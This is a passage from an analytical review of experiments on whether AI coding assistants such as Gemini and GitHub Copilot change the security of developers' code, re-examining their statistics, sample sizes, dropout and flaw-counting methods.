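*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, published in March 2026, is the largest of the four experiments. It had 159 participants in three groups of 53. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, a chat assistant, one used the paid version, and one used no AI. The researchers recruited participants through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The participants came from 42 countries and averaged six and a half years of programming experience.

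Participants completed a small web application in Python that lets users register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. They worked on their own computers, had two days to hand it in and reported spending an average of 144 minutes on it. They were asked to pay attention to security. The instructions did not mention that the study compared AI tools, because one person in a pilot had quit after learning that they would have to work without one. In the final survey, 34 of the 47 unassisted developers with working code said they would have liked help from an AI.

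The researchers also had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. They excluded seven people in that group who admitted using it, and another 23 who had not used the assigned version of Gemini or had used a different tool. They could not check whether the rest told the truth. Any secret use of AI in the control group would have made the groups look more alike than they were.

Of the 159 solutions, 138 worked, and the researchers gave each of these one point for each of five flaws it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences was significant. The closest was between paid Gemini and no AI (p = 0.065). Developers with more programming experience wrote significantly more secure code.

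The five types of flaw moved very differently:

| Share of working solutions with the flaw | No AI (47) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Password storage improved the most. A secure application stores the result of a slow one-way calculation on the password and some random data, rather than the password itself, so that a thief who copies the database cannot easily recover the passwords. Eight developers mentioned asking Gemini about password storage, and one said it suggested approaches they would not have thought of. But another participant reported that Gemini's first answer stored passwords as plain text.

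Protection against cross-site request forgery barely differed between the groups. When someone is logged in to a website, their browser may attach proof of the login to every request it sends there, including one that a malicious page triggers without the user's knowledge. The usual defence is to put a secret value in the site's own forms and reject any request without it. An application works without this defence, and almost nobody added it. Only four participants mentioned taking measures against such requests, compared with 19 who mentioned SQL injection, and none said they found the problem difficult. The researchers take this as a sign that few developers were aware of the problem.

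The score is five minus the number of flaws, so the percentages also show how much each flaw contributed to a group's gain. The paid group scored 0.45 points higher than the unassisted group. Password storage accounts for 0.20 of this, cross-site scripting (in which a page runs text from one user as code in another user's browser) for 0.13, SQL injection for 0.07 and input validation for 0.05. The free group gained about 0.37 points on password storage and SQL injection together but lost about 0.13 on cross-site scripting and input validation. The average gain can therefore look modest even though the assistant at least halved the rate of one serious flaw.

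Gemini suggested question marks as the placeholders for user input in a database command. One participant was sure that the right symbol was `%s` and changed them, then found out that Gemini had been correct. The catch rate doesn't include such mistakes, because it counts only wrong suggestions that people fix.

The researchers conclude that Gemini can support developers but not replace experience, and that companies still need security tests and code reviews. They also see no security reason to pay for the more expensive version. These conclusions are a reasonable summary of the significance tests, but the average results were better with the assistant. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect modest effects. They had chosen its size to detect a medium-sized effect, and could use only 138 of the 159 solutions.

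Developers in all three groups had a higher opinion of their code than the raters did. The developers rated its security at 5.2 to 5.5 out of 7 on average, with almost no difference between those who had AI and those who did not.

### Security libraries in Java

Many programs use ready-made security libraries, for example to encrypt a connection or log users in. Even a sound library can leave an application exposed if the programmer switches off a check or forgets to request one. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, published in July 2026, calls this misuse and counts how often it happens.

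They recruited 44 professional developers through Freelancer, another freelance marketplace. Each had two hours to do two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without any AI. Participants could use all of Copilot's features, both inline completions and the chat assistant, and knew that the researchers would judge their code for security. The researchers recorded their screens and excluded five people for breaking the rules, for example by appearing to use AI on the task meant to be done without it.

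The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone completed it, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task used Google OAuth, a system that lets an application read part of a user's Google account without seeing the password. Participants had to write the authorization step for a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. Ten of the 22 developers without Copilot succeeded, in an average of 62 minutes. With Copilot, 20 of 22 succeeded, in an average of 23 minutes. This is the clearest benefit in any of the four experiments, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the participants' backgrounds (p = 0.007).

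Security was another matter. Two reviewers examined every solution that worked or needed only minor repairs, and not one was fully secure, with or without Copilot. They found three kinds of misuse in the encrypted connection:

- **An outdated or unspecified protocol version.** Older versions of the encryption protocol have known weaknesses, and leaving the version open may allow them. This affected 19 of the 22 solutions without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it.
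- **Accepting any certificate.** A certificate is a server's proof of identity. Two developers without Copilot and one with it wrote code that accepted all of them, so an attacker could pose as the server.
- **No check of the server's name.** A certificate may be genuine but belong to a different server. Nobody in either group checked.

The Google task produced six more:

- **Unprotected application secrets.** Participants wrote the secret that identifies the application to Google into the code, or left it in an unencrypted file.
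- **Unprotected access tokens.** These give access to the user's data. The task did not require participants to store them, but everyone who did so left them unencrypted.
- **No `state` value.** This random value ties Google's reply to the request that the user made, which protects against forged requests. Nobody used it.
- **No check that the other side is really Google.** Nobody included one.
- **No PKCE.** This extra step proves that the program collecting the authorization is the one that requested it. Nobody included it either.
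- **An unencrypted connection.** Two developers without Copilot used one, and nobody with Copilot did.

Copilot's only visible effect on misuse was therefore a handful of cases, too few to distinguish from chance. For several types of misuse, the experiment could not have detected harm from the assistant, because every developer without it made the mistake. For the missing name check, for example, b is 1 in the formula, so no assistant could raise the error rate further. The experiment could have detected an improvement on these types, but there was none.

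Twice as many developers had a working Google login with Copilot as without it, and all of these logins were insecure. If the code had gone into use, the assistant would have increased the number of flawed programs without making any single program worse, an effect that the finding of no difference doesn't capture.

Most participants thought their code was secure. Across both tasks, about 70% of the responses to the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely" were "agree" or "strongly agree". Only 11 of the 88 responses expressed disagreement, eight from people working without Copilot and three from people working with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Copilot users were less likely than the others to agree with the statement on the connection task and more likely to agree with it on the Google task, so the study did not find the consistent gap in confidence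 that Perry and colleagues found.

The researchers attribute the misuse to both the developers and the model. Only two participants deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot, although all knew that security counted. The researchers conclude that Copilot added no security risk in this setting compared with unassisted work, and that developers still need to check its code and keep up their knowledge of security.

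### The four designs side by side

The results in the last column use different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Assistant | Task | Time allowed | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | Inline completions from code-cushman-001 | Linked list in C | Two weeks | 58 students | Severe flaws per line no more than 10% above the unassisted group (p = 0.04 for code that compiled) |
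| Asare and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, based on Codex | Sign-in and payments functions in C | One hour each | 25, mostly students | Score out of 100, with and without: 77.3 and 80.9 (sign-in), 56.7 and 50.0 (payments) |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* | Free or paid Gemini | Web application in Python | Two days | 159, mostly freelance and company developers | Score out of 5: 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini, 2.26 with paid Gemini |
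| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | GitHub Copilot on GPT-4o | Encrypted connection and Google authorization in Java | Two hours for both | 44 professionals | No solution fully secure; working Google authorization in 20 of 22 cases with Copilot, 10 of 22 without |

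## Whether the five security experiments conflict statistically

The five experiments' estimates are closer together than the usual summary, in which one found harm and four found none. In the Stanford experiment, the one best known for finding harm, the odds ratio for secure code over all five tasks was 0.53, with a p-value of 0.056, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Perry and colleagues nonetheless write in their abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code".

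The evidence for the benefit that Asare and colleagues describe is even weaker. Their abstract associates Copilot with a more secure solution to the harder problem, but the p-value is 0.36. Later papers repeat this as a finding. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* lists it in a table of earlier results as improved security for complex tasks, and *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* repeats it without the p-value. The table in the first of these papers also credits Sandoval and colleagues with finding an increase of under 10% in severe flaws, but their assisted students had fewer severe flaws per line on average. The 10% was the increase that their statistical test was meant to rule out.

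### The estimates side by side

The table gives each study's estimate with its 95% interval. The intervals for Asare and colleagues' study and the experiment with Java security libraries were calculated from the published means and counts. The interval for Sandoval and colleagues' study is a rough reconstruction from a published p-value.

| Experiment | Measure | Estimate | 95% interval | With the assistant |
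|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Odds ratio for a secure answer, all tasks | 0.53 | 0.28 to 1.02 | Worse |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Ratio of severe flaws per line, functions that pass tests | 0.78 | about 0.4 to 1.2 | Better |
| Asare and colleagues, sign-in | Difference in score out of 100 | −3.6 | −12.6 to 5.3 | Worse |
| Asare and colleagues, payments | Difference in score out of 100 | +6.7 | −11.4 to 24.7 | Better |
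| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, free Gemini | Odds ratio for avoiding a flaw | 1.31 | 0.88 to 1.93 | Better |
| The same, paid Gemini | Odds ratio for avoiding a flaw | 1.54 | 1.06 to 2.25 | Better |
| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | Odds ratio for a safe protocol version | 1.4 | 0.3 to 7.2 | Better |

Six of the seven intervals are consistent with no effect. The exception is paid Gemini, which has a p-value of 0.025 before adjustment. The p-value rises to 0.065 after the researchers adjust for comparing three groups, and the adjusted interval runs from about 0.98 to 2.4.

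They also put the gain from paid Gemini at 10 percentage points, with an interval from 5.8 to 14.9. That interval can't be right, because one so far from zero would come with a p-value far below 0.06. Their separate intervals for the two groups imply a range of about 1 to 19 points for the gain before adjustment.

The Java experiment has no odds ratio for fully secure code because no participant wrote any. Even if 22 people all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 13%.

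### Many tests on few people

With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Perry and colleagues ran a separate regression for each task and adjusted for this risk of false positives with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter thresholds for smaller ones. With five tests, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If one is below its threshold, all the smaller ones count as significant too.

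| Task | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | 0.13 | 0.01 to 2.3 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| C strings | 2.6 | 0.5 to 14 | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| Database | 0.41 | 0.08 to 2.0 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Sandboxed directory | 0.58 | 0.09 to 3.6 | 0.562 | 0.05 |

No task passes, though encryption comes closest. The odds ratio for signing is almost as extreme, but only four of the 47 participants wrote a fully secure answer, which is too few for a regression to estimate much. The regression's coefficient for student status has a standard error of about 40 million, which typically happens when nobody in one category has the outcome.

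The significant results in the paper's text come from other tests, which compare the two groups on one kind of answer or mistake at a time. The correction does not cover these tests. On encryption, 17 of the 33 assisted participants wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 unassisted ones (p = 0.017). This result remains significant under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better (p = 0.02). On signing, the published paper gives p = 0.039, but the exact test gives 0.07, which is not significant.

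Nearly all of these differences point towards harm, but they aren't independent, because each one compares the assisted group with the same 14 people. If those 14 happened to be better at security than their coursework and experience suggest, the assisted group would look worse on several tasks at once.

Uncorrected tests are common in this field. *SoK* (Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, 2023) reviewed 54 papers on how software developers and administrators deal with security. Of the 41 studies that reported p-values, 31 corrected none of them, although some may not have needed to. The three studies with the most tests, up to 75 in one study, made no correction.

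Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't always remove an effect. In the Gemini experiment, 19 of the 47 unassisted developers with working code stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 of the 91 who used either version of Gemini. A standard test on those counts gives p = 0.006, or 0.03 after multiplying by five to correct for the five types of flaw. This is better evidence of a benefit from Gemini than the overall score.

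### A significant result next to a non-significant one

A significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another don't necessarily conflict, though people often treat them as a contradiction. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern argued this in 2006 with an example in which one study estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be due to chance.

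In the Gemini experiment, paid Gemini differs significantly from no AI before adjustment (p = 0.025), but free Gemini does not (p = 0.18). The direct comparison between the paid and free versions shows no significant difference (p = 0.68), though someone who saw only the first two p-values might conclude that it is worth paying.

The two 2022 studies are easier to reconcile when compared only on C, the one language they share. On the C task in the Stanford experiment, the adjusted odds ratio was 2.6 in the assisted group's favour, with an interval from 0.5 to 14. Sandoval and colleagues' estimate also favours the assisted group. Neither study excludes a modest effect in either direction, so their results for C do not conflict.

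### What each study could have detected

Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "the code is secure", the calculation is short. If a share p of people have the outcome, and the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

A difference is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An estimate falls above or below the true value about equally often, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. To reach it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest reliably detectable difference is therefore about

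2.8 · √(p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

For outcomes near 50%, this gives the following values.

| Experiment | People compared | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Asare and colleagues, payments | 10 and 8 | 66 points |
| Asare and colleagues, sign-in | 10 and 10 | 63 points |
| Perry and colleagues | 33 and 14 | 45 points |
| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | 22 and 22 | 42 points |
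| Sandoval and colleagues | 29 and 29 | 37 points |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, paid Gemini and no AI | 47 and 50 | 28 points |

The Stanford experiment could reliably detect only very large effects on a single task. If the assistant had lowered the share of secure answers from 70% to 30%, the difference would have gone undetected more than one time in five. Assigning two people to the assistant for each one without it had little effect on this, since splitting the 47 participants evenly would have lowered the detectable difference only to 41 points. The main problem is too few participants. Detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 100 people in each group, and detecting one of 10 points takes about 390.

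The Java experiment found a gap of this size in whether the code worked, not in how secure it was. With Copilot, 91% of developers had a working Google login, compared with 45% without it.

Pooling answers across tasks makes smaller differences detectable, because each person contributes several answers. The Stanford experiment has 165 assisted and 70 unassisted answers over its five tasks. If all the answers were unrelated, the detectable difference would fall to about 20 points there, and to about 13 points between paid Gemini and no AI. The observed gaps were smaller, at about 13 points in the Stanford experiment, by the counts in the published paper, and 10 points between paid Gemini and no AI. Counting flaws also gives more information than labeling programs secure or insecure, since a program with nine flaws and a program with one are both "insecure". This is partly why Sandoval and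 colleagues could learn something useful from 58 students.

Only the Gemini researchers' target can be translated into these terms. They planned for a "medium" effect, which with their scores means a gap of about 0.6 flaws out of five between the best and worst groups. They found a gap of 0.45. Their study was the largest of the five but still slightly too small to reliably detect the effect that seems to be present.

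Ortloff and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. Only 9.3% of the papers they reviewed contained a power analysis. In the 20 studies that reported enough detail to calculate it, average power was 74% for large effects, 46% for medium and 13% for small. They warn that readers may dismiss a non-significant result as irrelevant even when the effect is large. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) likewise say that sample sizes in the literature on AI-written code are probably too small.

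### Why significant effects from small studies are too large

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 33 people in one group and 14 in the other, the standard error is about 16 points when the shares are near 50%, so a difference has to be at least 31 points to be significant. Suppose the assistant lowers the share of secure answers by 15 points. The experiment would then find a significant effect only about 16% of the time. Every significant estimate would be at least twice the true effect, and the average would be about 40 points. In 2014, Gelman and John Carlin called this an error of magnitude, as distinct from an error of sign, in which the significant estimate is in the wrong direction. Errors of sign would be rare in this example.

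On the encryption task in the Stanford experiment, the odds ratio of 0.12 would mean that the assistant cut the odds of secure code by 88%. The assistant probably did some harm, since it sometimes suggested a trivial cipher that many people accepted, but the true reduction is probably smaller.

The same caution applies to results that favor the assistant. In the Java experiment, the adjusted odds ratio for producing a working Google login with Copilot is about 29, with an interval from roughly 2.5 to more than 300. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 12. Copilot almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

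### Ruling out harm

An ordinary test assumes that the groups are equal. Noisy data make that assumption hard to reject, so a bad study can look like evidence of safety. The non-inferiority test that Sandoval and colleagues used instead assumes that assisted students leave over 10% more severe flaws per line than the others. With that test, noisy data make it harder to rule out an increase that large.

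The study excluded a 10% disadvantage for the assisted group on functions that compile (p = 0.04). It narrowly failed to do so on functions that pass the tests (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group did better there, with an average 22% lower.

The conclusion also depends on the margin. Based on the published figures for functions that pass, the p-value would have been about 0.03 with a margin of 20% and about 0.09 with a margin of 5%. A test of whether the assisted students did better would have given about 0.13. Sandoval and colleagues released their data so that others could apply different margins.

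Asare and colleagues did not run a test of this kind, and their results would not have passed one with a 10% margin. On the sign-in problem, people with Copilot left 19% more types of flaw than people without it, so the estimate itself is outside the margin. On the payments problem, people with Copilot left 13% fewer, but with 18 people the test's p-value would be about 0.1.

The Gemini experiment would have passed this test, although its researchers report only that they found no significant difference. At the unfavourable end of the interval for the free version, the odds of avoiding a flaw fall by 12%. That would raise the share of flaws present from the unassisted group's average of 64% to 67%, a relative increase of about 5%. The high starting rate makes the test easier to pass, because a 10% margin then allows more additional flaws. Still, for an ordinary web application, this is better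 evidence against a general increase in flaws than "no significant difference" suggests.

### Where two studies do differ

The Stanford and Gemini experiments both yield an odds ratio over five items per person, so we can test the gap between them. We compare the odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, where their sampling error is closer to normal. The Stanford estimate is −0.63 with a standard error of 0.33. The estimate for free Gemini is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.20, and for paid Gemini it is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.19. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here about 0.39 for free Gemini and 0.38 for paid. The gaps are therefore 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.006, so chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large.

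Three things weaken the comparison. First, the two odds ratios measure different outcomes. Perry and colleagues checked whether a whole answer was secure, while the Gemini researchers checked whether an application avoided each of five flaws. An odds ratio of 0.5 on one scale therefore has no exact equivalent on the other.

Second, both calculations treat several results from one person as if they came from different people. The Stanford standard error of 0.33 is about what 235 unrelated answers would give, but a participant who knows a lot about security will tend to do well on several tasks. If each person's answers had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the standard error would be about a third larger, the pooled p-value would rise from 0.056 to about 0.16, and the gaps to Gemini would shrink to 1.9 and 2.2 standard errors. The Gemini figures seem less affected by this problem. The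 researchers found that the scores did not vary more than their model assumed, and a simple comparison of average scores, which counts each person once, gives an unadjusted p-value of about 0.05 for paid Gemini.

Finally, these studies are at the two ends of the range, and the extremes of any set of studies lie further apart than two picked at random. Among five equally precise studies of the same effect, the largest gap would exceed 2.7 standard errors about 5% of the time. By that standard, only the comparison with paid Gemini is surprising, and only if we ignore the correlation.

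A real difference between the two settings is still more likely than not. The experiments used models from different generations on different tasks, so the effect of an assistant is unlikely to be identical in both settings. But the statistics alone can't show which of these differences mattered.

### People missing from the analysis

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the researchers analyse everyone they assigned, or lose people for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Sandoval and colleagues lost 47 of their 105 students. The remaining groups were about equal in size, but students with the assistant may have left for different reasons from those without it.

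Almost as many students left as stayed, so the dropouts could change the answer. Suppose that equal numbers left each group, and that the unassisted students who left would have written code like that of the unassisted students who stayed. If the assisted students who left would have produced severe flaws per line at 1.5 times the unassisted rate, the overall ratio for functions that pass the tests would rise from 0.78 to about 1.1, which is the margin. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 don't account for it.

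The researchers removed 30 of the 189 people who finished the Gemini experiment for breaking the rules on AI use. They removed 12% of the group without AI, 21% of the free Gemini group and 15% of the paid Gemini group. Those who ignored Gemini may have been confident programmers who didn't need it, and removing them would make the Gemini groups look worse. Those who secretly used AI in the group without it may have been struggling, and removing them would make that group look better, so both biases would hide a benefit of Gemini. Medical researchers often guard against this by also analysing everyone in their assigned group, including people who broke the rules.

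The Java experiment also lost many people. Of the 75 who registered, 44 were in the analysis, and 26 of the other 31 left before they started. Someone who never begins a task can't leave because of how the assistant affects it, so these losses reduced the study's statistical power without biasing the comparison.

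## How the choice of measure changes the result

Researchers can find the same flaws in the same programs and reach opposite conclusions, depending on what they divide the number of flaws by. The linked-list experiment by Sandoval and colleagues is a clear example, because they published enough counts for readers to calculate the result in several ways.

### Flaws in total, per function and per line

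The 29 students with the assistant left 451 severe flaws in functions that compiled, and the 29 without it left 290. But the assisted students had more functions that compiled (204, compared with 139), so the gap per function is much smaller (2.21 severe flaws, compared with 2.09).

| Measure | Assisted group compared with the other | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total severe flaws | 56% more | How much risk is there if all the code goes into use? |
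| Severe flaws per function | 6% more | How risky is one finished piece of the program? |
| Severe flaws per line | Fewer (22% fewer in functions that passed the tests) | How densely do flaws occur in the code? |

The total matters most if the extra functions go into use and nobody would have written them without the assistant. If the program needs all its functions, the total is misleading and the figure per function is fairer, because the unassisted students would eventually have had to write the missing functions and would have introduced flaws in them too.

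Counting flaws per line makes longer code look better. A 20-line function with two flaws has 0.10 flaws per line. If the assistant writes the same function in 25 lines with the same two flaws, the figure falls to 0.08, a 20% improvement with no change in the number of flaws. In functions that passed the tests, the number of severe flaws per function was about 5% higher for the assisted students, but the number per line was 22% lower. For length alone to explain this difference, their functions would have to be about a third longer.

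The method of averaging may also contribute. Sandoval and colleagues averaged each student's ratio of flaws to lines, so a student who finished one short function counts as much as a student who finished all 11. Suppose one student leaves two flaws in 10 lines and another leaves ten flaws in 100 lines. The average of their ratios is 0.15, but the pooled ratio, 12 flaws in 110 lines, is 0.11. Averaging by student is defensible because the researchers assigned students, not lines, to groups. Readers could also calculate the pooled ratio from the data and scripts that Sandoval and colleagues released.

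The published totals also don't match the rows for individual functions in the same table, which add up to 443 severe flaws in 226 functions for the assisted group and 306 in 169 for the other. By this count, the assisted students left 45% more flaws in total and 8% more per function. About half of that 8% is because they finished more of the functions in which everyone makes many mistakes, such as the one that updates an item (24 students, compared with 14). At the unassisted group's rate for each function, they would have left 426 flaws, about 4% fewer than they did. Whichever figures are right, the assisted group left more severe flaws in total, slightly more per function and fewer per line.

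The same difficulty arises with coding agents. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two agents each build 100 web applications twice, with and without a paragraph of security requirements in the request. With the paragraph, the agents installed more ready-made packages, some of which had known vulnerabilities that public databases list as advisories. Among 86 pairs of applications, the average number of high-severity advisories per application rose by 79%, from 2.19 to 3.93. The number per package fell by 18% when Andročec pooled all the packages, but rose by 1% when he averaged the applications' individual rates.

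Andročec concludes that the difference disappears after adjusting for the number of packages. But the agents installed the extra packages because of the security paragraph, so dividing by the number of packages removes part of the paragraph's effect. Dividing by lines or functions has the same drawback, since an assistant changes how many of them people write.

### Grading only the code that works

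Most of these experiments assess security only in code that works. This makes sense because unfinished code can contain few flaws by doing very little. One participant in the experiment by Asare and colleagues wrote sign-in code that did not compile and scored 100 out of 100 for security. But an assistant also changes who finishes, so comparing only working code can make the assistant look harmful when it is not.

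Suppose that 22 people try a task alone and only the ten strong programmers among them finish. Another 22 try it with an assistant, and ten strong programmers and ten weak ones finish. Strong programmers write secure code 60% of the time and weak ones 20%, and the assistant changes neither figure. Without the assistant, six of the ten finished programs (60%) are secure. With it, eight of the 20 (40%) are secure, six from strong programmers and two from weak ones. The share of finished programs that are secure is 20 percentage points lower with the assistant, even though it makes neither group's code less secure.

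Counting everyone who started gives a fuller picture:

| Outcome among 22 people | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 6 | 8 |
| Working and insecure | 4 | 12 |
| Not working | 12 | 2 |

The assistant has produced two additional secure programs and eight additional insecure ones. Whether this is a good result depends on what happens to the insecure programs.

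The Google login task in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* has the same numbers of finishers as this example. Developers with more experience of programming or of the library were more likely to finish, so the unassisted finishers were probably a stronger group. Any bias would have made Copilot look worse than it was. The reviewers also graded code that needed only minor repairs, which may have reduced the imbalance. The bias had no effect on the share of secure solutions, because both strong and weak developers wrote insecure ones.

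In the experiment by Asare and colleagues, leaving out failed solutions would again bias the comparison against Copilot on the payments problem, which ten of 12 people solved with it and eight of 13 without it. On the sign-in problem, ten of 13 succeeded with Copilot and ten of 12 without it, so the bias could slightly favour Copilot. Asare and colleagues also published security scores for the solutions they left out. When all 25 participants are counted, the gap in Copilot's favour on the payments problem is still about 7 points. On the sign-in problem, the gap against Copilot grows from about 4 points to 7, partly because one person working without Copilot got a perfect score for code that did not compile.

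In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, 47 of 53 developers without AI handed in working code, compared with 41 of 53 with free Gemini and 50 of 53 with paid Gemini. If the weakest developers were the ones who failed, comparing scores only among those who succeeded makes free Gemini look better than it was and paid Gemini slightly worse. Free Gemini's lead over the group without AI would disappear if six more of its users had finished, matching that group's 47, and all six had scored zero out of five. No free Gemini user with working code scored below one, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

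Perry and colleagues kept unfinished answers in the total, so answers they could not grade count as not secure. Over the five tasks, 31 of 165 assisted answers were secure (19%), compared with 22 of 70 unassisted ones (31%). Leaving out the ungradable answers gives 31 of 134 (23%) and 22 of 58 (38%). This widens the gap only from 13 points to 15, so this choice does not explain why their result differs from the others.

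### When nearly everyone fails

An experiment cannot show that an assistant makes things worse if almost everyone in every group gets the worst possible result, a problem called a floor effect. The Java experiment has a floor effect on its main outcome, since no solution was fully secure. This is partly because it counted an encrypted connection as insecure if the code did not check the server's name, and nobody's did. Without that requirement, at most three of the 22 unassisted connections and four of the 22 assisted ones would have counted as secure, which is still too few for a useful comparison.

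The Gemini experiment has a floor effect on one part of its score. More than nine in ten working applications in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, so this flaw makes up a fifth of the score but does almost nothing to distinguish the groups. Across all five flaws, the share avoided was 9.1 percentage points higher for developers with paid Gemini than for those without AI. Excluding cross-site request forgery, the gap is 11.3 points. Researchers can avoid floor effects by testing tasks on a few people first and keeping the ones that about half of them get right.

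### Finding the flaws

All five teams relied mainly on people to read the code, but software can also check it. Static analysis tools look for patterns that match known flaws without running the program. Dynamic tools run the program, often with many random inputs (fuzzing), and check for failures.

Asare and colleagues tried CodeQL, a common static analysis tool, but it missed every flaw in their test samples. They checked their setup by running it on examples from CodeQL's own repository, where it found the flaws. The Java team tried CryptoGuard, which has a reputation for precision, but it missed the mistakes that mattered in the connection task. No tool existed for the Google task. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), one reason for such failures is that pattern-based rules cannot detect a missing permission check or a flaw that appears only when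 the program runs. Many of the flaws in these experiments are missing checks.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) measured how often two static analyzers, Semgrep and CodeQL, are wrong. People checked 1,080 pieces of AI-written code and judged 61% of them secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, close to the human figure, and CodeQL classified 80% as secure. But only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human verdict on the same piece of code. If those figures cover every sample, someone who called all the code secure would also have matched the human verdict 61% of the time, as often as CodeQL.

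On the same assumption, the figures imply that Semgrep missed about 44% of the vulnerable samples and raised a false alarm on about 30% of the secure ones. CodeQL missed about 74% and raised a false alarm on about 16%. This matters for any comparison between two groups. If a tool flags a share s of vulnerable programs and a share f of secure ones, a true difference of d between the groups shows up as

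(s − f) · d

The rate at which a tool flags vulnerable programs minus the rate at which it flags safe ones (s − f) is about 0.27 for Semgrep and 0.09 for CodeQL. If an assistant raised the share of vulnerable programs by 20 points, Semgrep would show an increase of about 5 points and CodeQL about 2. A study that relied on either tool could easily report no difference.

This calculation assumes that the tool makes the same mistakes in both groups. If it doesn't, the result can favor either group. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared code that language models wrote as ordinary assistants with code they wrote as security-minded ones. CodeQL found fewer types of weakness in the security-minded code (29 versus 37), while another tool, Snyk Code, found more (12 versus 10). Coverage also differs by language. In Andročec's experiment, static tools reported about seven problems per application in Python and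 in Node.js, but only 0.6 in PHP. Dynamic tools, which were the same for all three languages, reported about 11 in each. Andročec therefore draws no conclusion about which language is safer.

Running the code avoids most false alarms, because a crash is usually a real bug. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) argues for attacking code that has already passed static analysis, since even several static tools together can miss many vulnerabilities. Sandoval and colleagues decided against fuzzing because it was hard to tell which failures came from the same flaw. Fuzzing would also have undercounted the flaws, because a program that crashes early never reaches the later ones.

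Human reviewers agree with one another far more than these tools agree with people. Cohen's kappa between reviewers was 0.96 for Asare and colleagues and 0.97 in the Java experiment, while the figures from Firouzi and Ghafari imply a kappa between tool and people of roughly 0.27 for Semgrep and 0.10 for CodeQL. But reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because two people working from the same list of flaws will both miss any that aren't on it. Asare and colleagues checked for 13 types of flaw and acknowledge that others were possible. The Gemini researchers ran two static tools after their manual review to catch flaws they had missed.

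The main drawback of manual review is the time it takes, which was just over an hour per program in the linked-list experiment. At that rate, reviewing the 780 programs needed to reliably detect a 10-point difference would require more than 800 hours.

### A proposal for common procedures

Egli and Balebako want researchers to replace this mix of methods with one automated procedure for comparing code written by people, by language models, and by the two together. All three get the same written exercise. The software runs each answer in an identical isolated environment and tests whether it works. Ruff, a static analysis tool with more than 800 rules for Python, then checks the answers that pass. A database stores the settings and results so that others can repeat the study.

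They tried it on 13 exercises, which they gave to five OpenAI models 60 times each. Of the 3,900 planned answers, 3,832 ran and 2,615 were correct, so about a third never reached the security check. Egli and Balebako advise researchers to collect extra answers to make up for such losses. Extra answers restore the sample size but don't balance the groups, because the answers that pass still come disproportionately from stronger programmers or models. Requiring code to work before checking its security therefore introduces the same bias as in the example with 22 people, although the requirement is meant to make the comparison fair. A better procedure would also report how many people in each group ended up with working secure code, working insecure code and no working code.

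Egli and Balebako used a single static analysis tool, Ruff. They chose static analysis because it gives the same result every time, and they acknowledge that it ignores context. However, it also repeats the same mistakes every time. Their choice is open to Firouzi and Ghafari's general criticism of the field, that such tools are not reliable enough to be the only measure of security. In Egli and Balebako's trial, Ruff flagged too few problems for a statistical conclusion.

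The human side of the trial was also weak. Egli and Balebako recruited no programmers and instead took existing solutions from the internet, including about five high-ranking ones for each puzzle from a popular programming contest. All of these worked, which they acknowledge is a ceiling effect. They also did not test anyone working with an assistant, which is the condition the five experiments disagree about.

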